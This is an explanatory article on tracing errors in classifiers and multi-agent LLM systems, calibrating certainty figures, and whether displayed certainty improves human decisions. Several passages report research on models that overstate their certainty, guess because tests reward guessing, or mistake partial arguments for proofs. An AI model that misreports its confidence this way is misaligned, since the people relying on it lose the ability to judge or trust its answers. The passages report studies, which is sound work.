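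Chakarov and colleagues compare this to an election that one candidate wins by 56 votes to 45. No single vote decided the result, but each vote for the winner contributed to it. One way to measure a voter's influence is to imagine the others voting in different ways and count how often that voter would decide the outcome.

Their program, Psi, applies this idea to training labels. For many alternative labellings of the training data, it checks whether changing a particular example's label would change the result for the misclassified car. Examples whose labels often change the result get a high score. Training a new model every time would take too long, so Psi estimates the effect from values saved during the original training.

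In 2016, Chakarov and colleagues tested Psi by adding errors to 10% of the training labels. On real data, when the errors followed a pattern, as the mislabelled cars do, Psi identified a significant fraction of them. With random errors, its success depended on the data. Changing the labels of high-scoring examples improved the classifier, but it began to get worse once the changes reached examples that scored below 0.28. An engineer should therefore use the scores to decide which labels to inspect first, not to change labels automatically. Psi also found more faulty labels when it started from several misclassified inputs, which is another reason to group errors before tracing them.

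Psi worked only with two fairly simple kinds of classifier, but the same question applies to the nine bittern clips that were classified as another species. If the engineer finds training recordings labelled "owl" with a bittern booming in the background, correcting those labels may help more than adding new recordings.

### Errors made with high certainty

Users are least likely to catch errors that come with high certainty. In the earlier example, the volunteer accepted 100 clips with a certainty of 98% without listening to them, and let through two false records. Raising the threshold enough to remove those two would also have removed clips of real bitterns with equally high scores.

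An engineer should expect about two such errors in those 100 clips. Ten would suggest that the certainty figures are wrong, or that the new recordings differ from those used to test the software.

High certainty can also help engineers identify the cause of an error. A wrong result that only just passed the threshold may come from a difficult clip, while one with a very high score is more likely to come from something the model has learned wrongly. For instance, a classifier trained on cars labelled as animals may give a car a high score for "animal". The engineer in the marsh might therefore look at the nine clips with a high score for another species before the 18 near misses. Lowering the threshold would not correct those nine, and a user might record a bird that was never there.

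Sometimes the model is right and the label used to test it is wrong. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) worked with 400 photographs that a classifier had apparently misidentified. They placed 17 of them in a category for images whose official label might be incorrect. An engineer who retrained a model to match incorrect labels would make it worse.

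### Do explanations help people understand errors?

Shen and Huang used these photographs to test whether explanations help people understand what an image classifier has done. They showed 150 online workers photographs with the correct labels and told them an algorithm had mislabeled each one. The workers had to pick the algorithm's label from five options. In one condition, they also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the result.

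The maps made people worse at the task. In the first experiment, they chose correctly 73% of the time with the maps and 81% without them. In the second, which used separate groups of workers and the same photographs in both conditions, the figures were 63% and 73%.

In both experiments, saliency maps clearly made people less accurate on two kinds of error. When the classifier had confused similar-looking objects, accuracy in the second experiment was 66% with the maps and 84% without them. When it had inferred an object from the surroundings, such as a shower curtain in a bathroom that had none, accuracy was 41% with the maps and 59% without them. A saliency map shows which part of a picture was important, but not what the algorithm took it for. People who could have guessed the answer from the whole object may have concentrated on the highlighted part instead. When the classifier had judged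 an object by only one of its parts, people did slightly better with the maps, but that difference could be due to chance.

Examples from the training data had a different drawback. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) asked 349 people recruited online to rate, from 1 to 5, how correct a program's readings of handwritten digits were. Some participants saw the three training images that were most similar to each digit by the program's measure. If it had read a 6 as a 0, for example, they saw three zeros that looked like sixes. The others saw three unrelated digits.

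These explanations had no clear effect on how people rated correct readings, but they made wrong readings seem more correct. On average, people rated wrong readings 1.82 with explanations and 1.62 without them in the first experiment, and 1.40 and 1.24 in the second. The effect was small, and people still recognised these readings as wrong. Ford and colleagues suggest that the examples showed people a program working consistently from mislabelled data. That information could help an engineer trace an error, but it might make a user too lenient when deciding whether to accept a result.

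The participants in these studies were not engineers and did not have to repair anything. An engineer could read the classifier's wrong answer in the log instead of guessing it, and could check the labels of the three similar zeros. The experiments are good evidence that an explanation can leave people with a poorer understanding of an error, but they don't show whether this would happen to engineers.

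### When the error lies many steps back

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as web search. Multi-agent systems divide a task among several agents. An agent's trajectory is the record of its observations, reasoning and tool calls. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this record to the traces that programmers inspect when ordinary software fails.

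Suppose an agent has to report whether bitterns called less often this year than last. At step 3, a download stops early, and the agent receives only half of this year's recordings. At step 7, it correctly counts the calls in those files. At step 12, it writes that the number of calls has halved. The error becomes visible at step 12, but rewriting that sentence would not fix the incomplete download that caused it.

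Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a *decisive error* as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If *Z* is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, a mistake at step *t* is decisive when

*Z*(original run) = 1 and *Z*(run with step *t* corrected) = 0.

If several steps meet this condition, the researchers choose the earliest, which in the bittern example is the download.

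In a study of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, three experts spent about 84 hours identifying the agent and step responsible, or roughly 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations. At best, language models identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

One reason may be that the logs recorded what each agent produced but not what it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that developers could not reliably identify the cause from such logs in at least 21% of the 184 failures. In the bittern example, such a log would contain the count from step 7 but might not show which files the agent had counted.

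Chen and colleagues recorded 220 failed runs in full, including the agents' inputs and a description of each system's setup. With all of this, their main method identified the faulty step in 30% of cases. That fell to 19% without the inputs and 17% without the inputs or the description. Finding the responsible component was easier, and the extra information raised accuracy from 54% to 66%. Rerunning the system from a suspected step, to test whether a change would help, raised accuracy for the step only to 33%. The tests used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so newer models may do better.

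The right answer also depends on how researchers define responsibility. Suppose that at step 9 a second agent had to check the number of downloaded files against the recorder's list, and failed to notice that half were missing. Zhang, Yin and colleagues would still choose the download at step 3 as the decisive error. Chen and colleagues would choose step 9, because the system could have recovered until that check failed. An engineer might want to repair both, but a benchmark counts only one as correct. Even when Chen and colleagues' annotators worked from a single definition, their initial agreement about the step was only 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

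In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) try to separate the decisive error from its consequences. Their method starts at the final failure and works backwards through the steps that supplied information to it. A language model marks where an error entered, where later steps passed it on, and where one of them corrected it. The method also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. It selects up to four candidate steps, and a language model judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. On the failures collected by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, the method found the decisive step more accurately than the previous best, by 3.45 percentage points for the hand-built system and 4.40 for the automatically generated ones.

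This method's final judgement is still a prediction about what would have happened. *DoVer* (2025) tests a suspected cause more directly by making a small change to the run, running it again and measuring the progress. This test is not conclusive either, because a language model can behave differently on a second run for reasons unrelated to the change.

People can make such changes by hand, although *DoVer* notes that this is hard on a large scale. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) presents a tool that lets developers inspect, control and alter the steps of a coding agent. In a study with twelve participants, the tool made them better at interpreting what an agent had done. This result is more encouraging than those of the experiments with photographs and digits, but the sample was small.

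Some failures, like the five bittern clips lost in the file transfer, have little to do with the model's judgement. *TRAIL* (2025) includes failed requests to other software in its classification of agent errors, along with errors in planning. For *When Agents Fail* (2026), Islam, Ayon and colleagues collected 1,268 posts and code snippets about bugs in agent software and recorded each bug's cause, its effect and the component it occurred in. An engineer who reads only the model's output could miss a fault in the code around it.

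Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that even detailed logs may not contain enough evidence to diagnose an error. They compare logging methods by ten criteria, including whether a log contains inputs and results, stated reasoning, and the agent's permissions. None covers how certain the model was at each step or which other actions it scored almost as highly. A log could therefore meet all ten criteria and show that an agent opened the wrong file, without showing whether the model had scored the right file almost as highly.

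## Where does a certainty figure come from, and when can it be believed?

A log that recorded how certain a model was at each step would help an engineer only if the figures meant what they appear to mean. A classifier that must choose one category usually gets its figures from the *softmax* formula, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If the raw scores are *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃, the probability of the first category is

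*p*₁ = exp(*z*₁) ÷ [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + exp(*z*₃)],

where exp(*z*) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power *z*.

Suppose a program has to decide whether a clip contains a bittern, wind or a barking dog, and gives them raw scores of 4, 2 and 1. The formula turns these into 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by the total gives 84%, 11% and 4%.

This calculation does not ensure that 84% of such clips contain a bittern. The formula also divides all the probability among the categories the developers chose, so a clip of a passing tractor must still be classed as a bittern, wind or a dog. Programs that score each species separately typically use a different formula, 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−*z*)], which would convert the same scores to 98%, 88% and 73%. These percentages need not add up to 100%.

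Softmax figures are often too high. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) traces this partly to training, which rewards a model for giving the right answer a high probability. Once a large model labels nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still improve its training score by pushing those probabilities closer to 100%. In one of the paper's training runs, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

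### Turning down the temperature

The simplest correction is to divide every raw score by the same number, called the *temperature*, before applying softmax. With a temperature of 2, the scores 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 63%, 23% and 14%. The order stays the same, so the program still answers "bittern" and makes as many mistakes as before.

Engineers choose the temperature using labelled examples that they kept out of training. For each example, they compute a penalty, −ln(p), where p is the probability that the program assigned to the right answer. The penalty is small when p is high and grows quickly as p approaches zero. They choose the temperature that gives the lowest average penalty.

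In a simplified example, 100 held-out clips all have the scores 4, 2 and 1, and 63 contain a bittern, 23 contain wind and 14 contain a dog. The average penalty is 1.05 at a temperature of 1, 0.90 at 2 and 0.95 at 4, so the engineer would choose 2. Real clips have different scores, but the method is the same, and the search takes a fraction of a second.

### Comparing certainty with results

To test calibration, an engineer sorts labelled results into groups with similar certainty and compares each group's average certainty with the share that was right. Suppose that of 100 results marked 90%, 78 are right, and of 100 marked 60%, 57 are right. The gaps are 12 and 3 percentage points. The *expected calibration error* averages the gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

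(100 ÷ 200) × 12 + (100 ÷ 200) × 3 = 7.5 points.

Only the first gap is good evidence of a fault. If the true chance were 90%, about 19 in 20 sets of 100 results would have between 84 and 96 right, so 78 is too few to put down to bad luck. Getting 57 right would be ordinary if the true chance were 60%.

Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on 19 combinations of model and dataset. For a model that identified 200 bird species in photographs, it cut the calibration error from 9.2 points to 1.9. They adjusted the model using 2,897 photographs and tested it on a different 2,897. The error fell in 18 of the 19 combinations, and in ten of them temperature scaling did better than all five more complicated methods they tried.

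A low average calibration error can hide poor calibration in particular groups. If a program is overconfident about owls and underconfident about quail, pooling the two can make its certainty figures look accurate. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025) warns that combining recordings from different datasets can hide a classifier's poor calibration in the same way. Two of the classifiers it tested, Perch v2 and ConvNeXt, showed almost no overconfidence, and their remaining calibration error came from certainty that was too low.

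An engineer could make a separate correction for each species, but rare species may have too few recordings for this. In *Beyond Discrimination* (2026), a correction shared across species substantially improved Perch's calibration and also improved BirdNET's. Attempts to predict the right correction for each species had mixed results.

### Why calibrated figures can be useless

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always states a certainty of 70% and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't show which answers are wrong.

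The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of how well certainty figures separate right results from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right result has a higher certainty than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right result ranks above every wrong one.

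The marsh software marked 100 clips 98% and 200 clips 31%, which gives it an AUROC of 0.80. Marking every clip 53% would lower the AUROC to 0.5. Halving the original figures, to 49% and 15.5%, would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.80, because the clips would stay in the same order. The volunteer could still use the halved figures to decide which clips to check first, but not whether a check is worth five minutes.

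The *Brier score* reflects both abilities. It is the average squared difference between the certainty and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong result marked 90% adds 0.81 to the total, and one marked 60% adds 0.36. Lower scores are better, and marking everything 50% always gives 0.25.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A program might give a clip a 50% chance of containing a bittern because wind covers the call, or because its training recordings included few bitterns. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatoric*. It comes from the input itself, so more training data would not remove it. The second kind is *epistemic*, meaning that more data could remove it.

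A single probability does not separate the two. An *ensemble*, a group of models trained separately for the same task, can give an estimate. The models might start from different random settings or learn from different samples of the data. The models' answers should mostly match where the training data settle the answer, but may differ where the data leave room for more than one.

Suppose four models estimate the probability that each of two clips contains a bittern. For the first clip, all four estimates are 50%. For the second, two are 95% and two are 5%. The average is 50% for both clips, but it comes from four uncertain estimates for the first and from confident estimates that conflict for the second.

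*Entropy* measures how widely probability is spread over the possible answers:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*.

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer has an equal share. With logarithms to base 2, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 for both clips. Engineers then calculate the entropy of each model's prediction and average the results, which gives 1 for the first clip and 0.29 for the second. Subtracting this average from the entropy of the averaged prediction gives an estimate of the epistemic part of the uncertainty, which is zero for the first clip and 0.71 for the second. More training recordings would therefore probably help only with the second clip.

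This estimate of uncertainty can be too low. If every training recording of a bittern also contains frogs, all four models may learn to detect frogs instead and give the same wrong answer with high certainty. An ensemble also takes several times as much computation to train and run as a single model.

### When inputs differ from the training data

Temperature scaling relies on new inputs resembling the held-out examples. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison from 2019 in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when inputs differed from the training data. On such inputs, the program makes more mistakes, and its certainty does not fall enough to match.

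Calibration can also fail when the sounds stay the same but bitterns are rarer, for the same reason that precision falls. If a certainty of 90% is correct in a marsh where 2% of clips contain a bittern, a clip with the same score has about a 47% chance of containing one in a marsh where 0.2% of clips do. This may be one reason why a BirdNET score of 0.99 corresponded to a median chance of only 83% in the search for threatened Australian species.

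A certainty figure can therefore be believed when someone has compared similar figures with the right answers under similar conditions. Before relying on the software in a new marsh, the volunteer could listen to 100 clips marked about 90% and check how many the software got right. This would take her more than eight hours, but she can't learn from the original test recordings whether the figure still holds in the new marsh.

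### Getting a certainty figure from a language model

A classifier's categories are fixed, but a language model can express the same answer in many ways. Researchers use four main methods to estimate a language model's certainty.

The first uses *word-level probabilities*, the scores by which a language model picks each fragment of text. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, so an answer of ten fragments, each with a probability of 95%, has a probability of 60%. To avoid penalising long answers, researchers often take a root of the product that matches the number of fragments. Here that is the tenth root, which gives 95%.

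Both figures measure how likely the wording is, not how likely the answer is to be true. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) gives the example of "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think". These split the probability of one correct answer between them, so the figure for each is lower than the model's certainty about Paris. *CLSGen* (2026) adds that the probabilities of the final words don't reflect all the reasoning that led to them.

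A single certainty figure for a whole paragraph is also of little use to a doctor who doubts one line of a patient summary. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tests 27 methods and describes one that splits an answer into claims and calculates the uncertainty of each.

Word-level probabilities are also becoming harder to obtain. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never supplied them to outside developers and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's GPT models were the only leading family that still supplied them.

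The second way is to ask the model for a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly sure". Any user can do this, but the model generates "90%" as it generates any other text, and the number may have little to do with its chance of being right. The wording of the request also affects the number. Hsiao warned models that they had been overconfident and told them to argue for both "true" and "false" before deciding. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether texts were faithful to their sources, combining the warning with reasoning about the answer cut its calibration error from 8.9 points to 3.8.

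Hsiao also compared stated certainty with word-level probabilities on the GPT models, using human ratings of summaries. From GPT-5.2 onwards, stated certainty was more reliable for the qualities on which raters agreed least, contrary to the usual advice to prefer word-level probabilities. The study covered judgements of text quality and faithfulness, but not mathematics, coding or other tasks with checkable answers.

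The third way is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates. The first could be read as a date in March or July, and the others were in June and January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Any one of these dates would have looked plausible, but the disagreement between them shows that the model was guessing.

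*Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) presented in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measures this disagreement. A program collects several answers, often ten, and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. It then calculates the entropy of the groups' shares. If seven answers name April, two name May and one names March, the entropy with natural logarithms is

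−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80.

The semantic entropy of ten answers is 0 if all ten agree in meaning and 2.30 if all ten differ. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than word-level measures in the original tests. But it detects only arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. If a model has learned a false date and repeats it ten times, the entropy is 0.

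The fourth way is to train a separate predictor. Engineers collect answers, label them right or wrong, and train a small program to predict the label from the answer or from the model's internal numbers as it produces the answer. A related method, the *semantic entropy probe*, learns to predict semantic entropy from those internal numbers. *SEReDeEP* (2025) says that such a probe loses about 10% of the precision but needs only one pass through the model instead of many answers. Like semantic entropy itself, the probe rates a mistake as certain if the model always makes it. A predictor trained on correctness can avoid this, but only if its training examples include similar mistakes.

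### How good are the figures from recent models?

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a certainty for each answer. The questions covered physical situations, calculations, the exact wording of books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

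Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better). A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, even though it was among the newest models, so a newer model is not necessarily well calibrated.

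The two best models did much worse on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. Scale AI calculates each model's calibration error on this test using the certainty the model states. An encyclopedia article on the test lists Scale AI's figures from February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 46 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 46% correctly, with an error of 50 points.

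Part of this difference comes from the measures. A Brier score improves when a model gets more answers right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 83% of the questions in ConfidenceBench. Some answers in the key for Humanity's Last Exam may also be wrong, around 30% of them for text-only chemistry and biology questions according to one investigation. Wrong answers in the key would make a model look overconfident when it was right. Even so, calibration errors of 46 and 50 points are far too large for anyone to assume that good calibration on one test carries over to harder questions.

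*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, on unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. In August 2026, the model listed 100 problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. Khaitan and colleagues removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model's average certainty for the other 87 was 62%, which would mean about 54 solutions, but it solved nine.

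The calibration error was 51 points, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the score for stating 50% on every problem. But the AUROC was 0.71, so the figures still helped to rank the problems. The model solved four of the 17 problems for which it stated a certainty of at least 75%, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician could use these figures to choose which problem to try first but would be badly misled about the odds of success. The estimate of the model's ranking ability is rough because it rests on only nine solutions, some of them closely related. Khaitan and colleagues also found that the model often mistook a promising partial argument for a full proof.

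Most users never ask for a percentage, so they have only the wording of an answer to go by. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models expressed doubt in only 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, so hedging was only slightly informative (AUROC 0.56).

The same study included questions that lacked necessary information, such as which person or thing they referred to. This is uncertainty in the input, and a model could resolve it by asking what the user meant. When models answered such questions anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time, yet only 5.7% of these answers mentioned the missing information or stated an assumption.

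### How training affects certainty

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Developers then train this *base model* to follow instructions and hold conversations. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares both versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. It measures the certainty each model assigned to each of the four options. Averaging the paper's results over the six models gives these calibration errors.

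| Source of the certainty figure | Base model (points) | Trained model in a chat (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's letter | 6 | 22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if the answer is right | 10 | 29 |
| Stated percentage | 39 | 61 |
| Stated phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 34 | 50 |

The extra training raised accuracy by about 5 points but made every kind of certainty figure less reliable. Stated certainty was the least reliable, unlike in Hsiao's study, but these models were smaller and judged three wrong options for each right one. The models were also, on average, 16 to 27 points more certain of an answer that appeared as their own than of the same answer from a user, depending on the method. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking the model how certain it is, which reduced the error in the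 certainty figures without retraining.

Base models tend to be calibrated because their training uses the same kind of penalty as the temperature calculation. Kalai and colleagues point out that if raising or lowering a model's probabilities would reduce the penalty, training should make that change. But they also show that calibration does not make a model truthful. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a base model to invent at least 20% of birthdays.

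Later training often uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model answers questions and a program rewards right answers. Suppose a model has two answers to a question, one with a 60% chance of being right and the other with 40%. If it gives them in those proportions, it is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it always gives the first, it is right 60% of the time. The reward therefore favours always giving the first answer, so that answer's word-level probability approaches 100% although its chance of being right is still 60%. Asking the question repeatedly would not reveal the uncertainty either, because the answers would all agree.

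In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) observed this rise while training the model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. Its average certainty rose from about 88% to over 98%, and its overconfidence from 31 to 36 points. They then trained the model to state a certainty after its reasoning, and rewarded the reasoning and the certainty separately. The reward for the certainty depended partly on how many of the model's attempts at the same question were right. Across five mathematics tests, this cut the calibration error from 43.5 points to 12.8, and the model was as accurate as with ordinary reinforcement learning.

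Training on examples of correct answers can also help. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares ways of training one small model on the same material, which included exercises in judging its own answers. After training on examples, the model had a calibration error of 3.4 points and an AUROC of 0.88. After reinforcement learning instead, the figures were 13.5 points and 0.81. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the damage to its calibration was reversible.

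### Do tests teach models to guess?

Kalai and colleagues blame part of the problem on how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while answering "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of ten popular tests they examined scored answers this way. A developer who tunes a model to do well on such tests therefore has a reason to make it guess.

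"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its certainty is above a threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% certain would lose 1 point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), so it should say that it doesn't know. A model that is 95% certain would gain half a point on average, so it should answer. As with the volunteer's decision to check a clip, how much certainty is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.

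The arithmetic shows that these tests reward guessing, but not how much they contribute to current models' overconfidence. Developers also use human ratings in training, and these may contribute too, since *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers. The argument about tests also applies more directly to saying "I don't know" than to stating a percentage. On an ordinary test, a model could guess on every question and label each guess 10% certain, and the labels would not change its score.

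Developers rarely publish the figures that would show whether their models' certainty is reliable. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. The older GPT-4 report included them. Scale AI publishes calibration errors for Humanity's Last Exam but ranks the models by accuracy.

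## Does showing certainty lead to better decisions?

Even a well-calibrated certainty figure may not improve decisions. The figure helps if the user then accepts more of the system's right results and rejects more of its wrong ones, which researchers call *appropriate reliance*. A user can come to trust a system more or less without relying on it more appropriately. Suppose the volunteer in the marsh accepts 80% of right results and 50% of wrong ones. After the software starts displaying its certainty, she accepts 70% and 40%. She has become more cautious but no better at telling right results from wrong ones.

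Whether this caution helps depends on how often the system is right. If half of its results are right, she decides correctly 65% of the time both before and after the change. If 90% are right, the share of her decisions that are correct falls from 77% to 69%. An experiment that measures only trust therefore can't show whether displaying certainty is useful.

### What the person has to add

People can use a certainty figure to decide when to rely on their own judgement, but this only improves decisions if their judgement is better than the system's in those cases. Suppose the software sorts 100 clips into "bittern" and "no bittern". It is 90% certain about 50 of them and 60% certain about the other 50. If these figures are calibrated, it gets 75 right.

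The volunteer accepts the first 50 answers, 45 of which are right, and decides the other 50 clips herself. If she gets 80% of these doubtful clips right, the total is 85 right answers (45 + 40). If she gets only half of them right, the total is 70, and she would have done better to accept all 100 answers.

A volunteer can improve the results even if she is less accurate than the software overall. For example, a volunteer who would get 80% of the doubtful clips right but only 60% of the others has an overall accuracy of 70%, below the software's 75%. If she decides only the doubtful clips and the software decides the rest, the combined accuracy rises to 85%.

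### Experiments before 2025

In *Investigating intelligibility for uncertain context-aware applications*, Lim and Dey (2011) tested one application that sensed location and another that sensed sound. They suspected that explanations might do harm when an application's certainty was very low. Explanations improved people's impressions of applications with high certainty but worsened their impressions of those that showed low certainty, even when these had behaved appropriately. The study measured understanding and impressions, so it doesn't show whether anyone made worse decisions.

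*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) measured the decisions of 72 online workers, who guessed whether people in 1994 American census data earned more than $50,000 a year. In each of 40 trials, a worker read a profile with details such as age and occupation, made a guess, and then chose between that guess and a program's prediction. Some workers also saw how certain the program was, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10" on similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

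Workers who weren't shown the program's certainty chose its prediction about equally often whatever the certainty was. Workers who were shown it chose the prediction more often when the certainty was above 80%, and seemingly less often when it was below 60%. They relied on the program more when it was more likely to be right, but their final answers were no more accurate.

The workers' guesses were right 65% of the time and the program's predictions 75%. The program was also more accurate than the workers at every level of certainty, because the profiles that were hard for it were hard for them too. When its certainty was high, the workers had usually made the same guess already, so showing the certainty could change few decisions. Switching to their own guesses when its certainty was low would not have helped either, because those guesses were even less accurate than the program's.

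Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tried to give some workers an advantage over the program by withholding marital status, the most informative detail, from it. This made no clear difference, perhaps because the program was almost as accurate without that detail. Experts who know things the program doesn't might benefit more from the certainty figures, but the experiment didn't include any such experts.

Microsoft's guidance for designers suggests that AI systems use phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…" to reduce overreliance. It cites a 2024 experiment in which 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The others read answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. In one of these groups, some answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", and in another, some began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's unclear, but".

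| Group | Agreed with the AI (%) | Answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 81 | 64 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78 | 68 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75 | 73 |
| No AI | 58 | 74 |

First-person hedges clearly improved accuracy, while the change with impersonal hedges could be due to chance. But people without the AI did at least as well as any other group, so the hedges mostly undid the harm from an AI that was wrong half the time.

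A system that is usually right might do worse with the same hedges. In the first-person group, a hedge on a wrong answer raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, a gain of 8.4 points. A hedge on a right answer lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2%, a loss of 3 points. If *r* is the share of hedged answers that are right, hedging improves accuracy only when

8.4 × (1 − *r*) > 3.0 × *r*,

which means when *r* is below about 74%. For the impersonal hedges, the limit is about 57%. These limits are rough, since they come from an exploratory analysis, but they show why a model should not hedge everything it writes.

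### Marking words, reasoning steps or whole answers

A long answer may contain one doubtful claim among several safe ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether marking the doubtful parts helps. The 192 participants had university degrees but no medical job. They were given eight difficult medical questions with answers written by GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. They could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

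One group saw only the answers, and a second saw them with uncertain words shaded in red. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, with a percentage for each part. The fourth saw a single bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
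| Answer only | 82.7 | 51.7 | 65.7 |
| Shaded words | 88.6 | 57.3 | 64.8 |
| Diagram of arguments | 82.0 | 51.9 | 64.6 |
| Bar for the whole answer | 76.6 | 55.1 | 61.7 |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shaded words raised the share of answers people accepted from 67% to 73%, but acceptance rose by about 6 points for both right and wrong answers. Perhaps shading a few words made the rest seem reliable. With the single bar, people accepted fewer right answers and more wrong ones, the opposite of what a certainty display should achieve, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

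The displays may have failed because the uncertainty figures were poor. Villavicencio and colleagues did not select answers with good figures, because they wanted to reproduce how current methods behave, including their overconfidence in wrong answers. The shading also came from word-level probabilities, which depend on the wording as well as the facts. We can't tell from this experiment alone whether people would have made good use of better figures.

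### Warnings in the right place

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared well-placed warnings with those a model could produce itself. It used recordings of a puzzle task in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks it from a set that the person can't see. If the person asks for "the pink piece" and there are two, the AI may pick the wrong one. In the study, 210 people read these exchanges and said whether they would accept each move. Only about 36% of the moves were right.

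| What people saw | Accepted right moves (%) | Accepted wrong moves (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79 | 78 |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79 | 57 |
| The description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 74 | 36 |
| The description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60 | 50 |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65 | 30 |

With the original message, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Describing the piece helped, even without any indication of certainty, because people could compare the description with what the person had asked for. Adding hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones cut acceptance of wrong moves to 36%. People then separated right moves from wrong ones about as well as those who could see the board.

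The researchers could place these hedges so well only because they already knew which moves were wrong. In the more realistic condition, they used the same wording but hedged when GPT-4.1 spread its stated probabilities over many pieces. They hedged 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, a precision of 69%. This was barely better than hedging at random, which would give about 64%, the share of all moves that were wrong.

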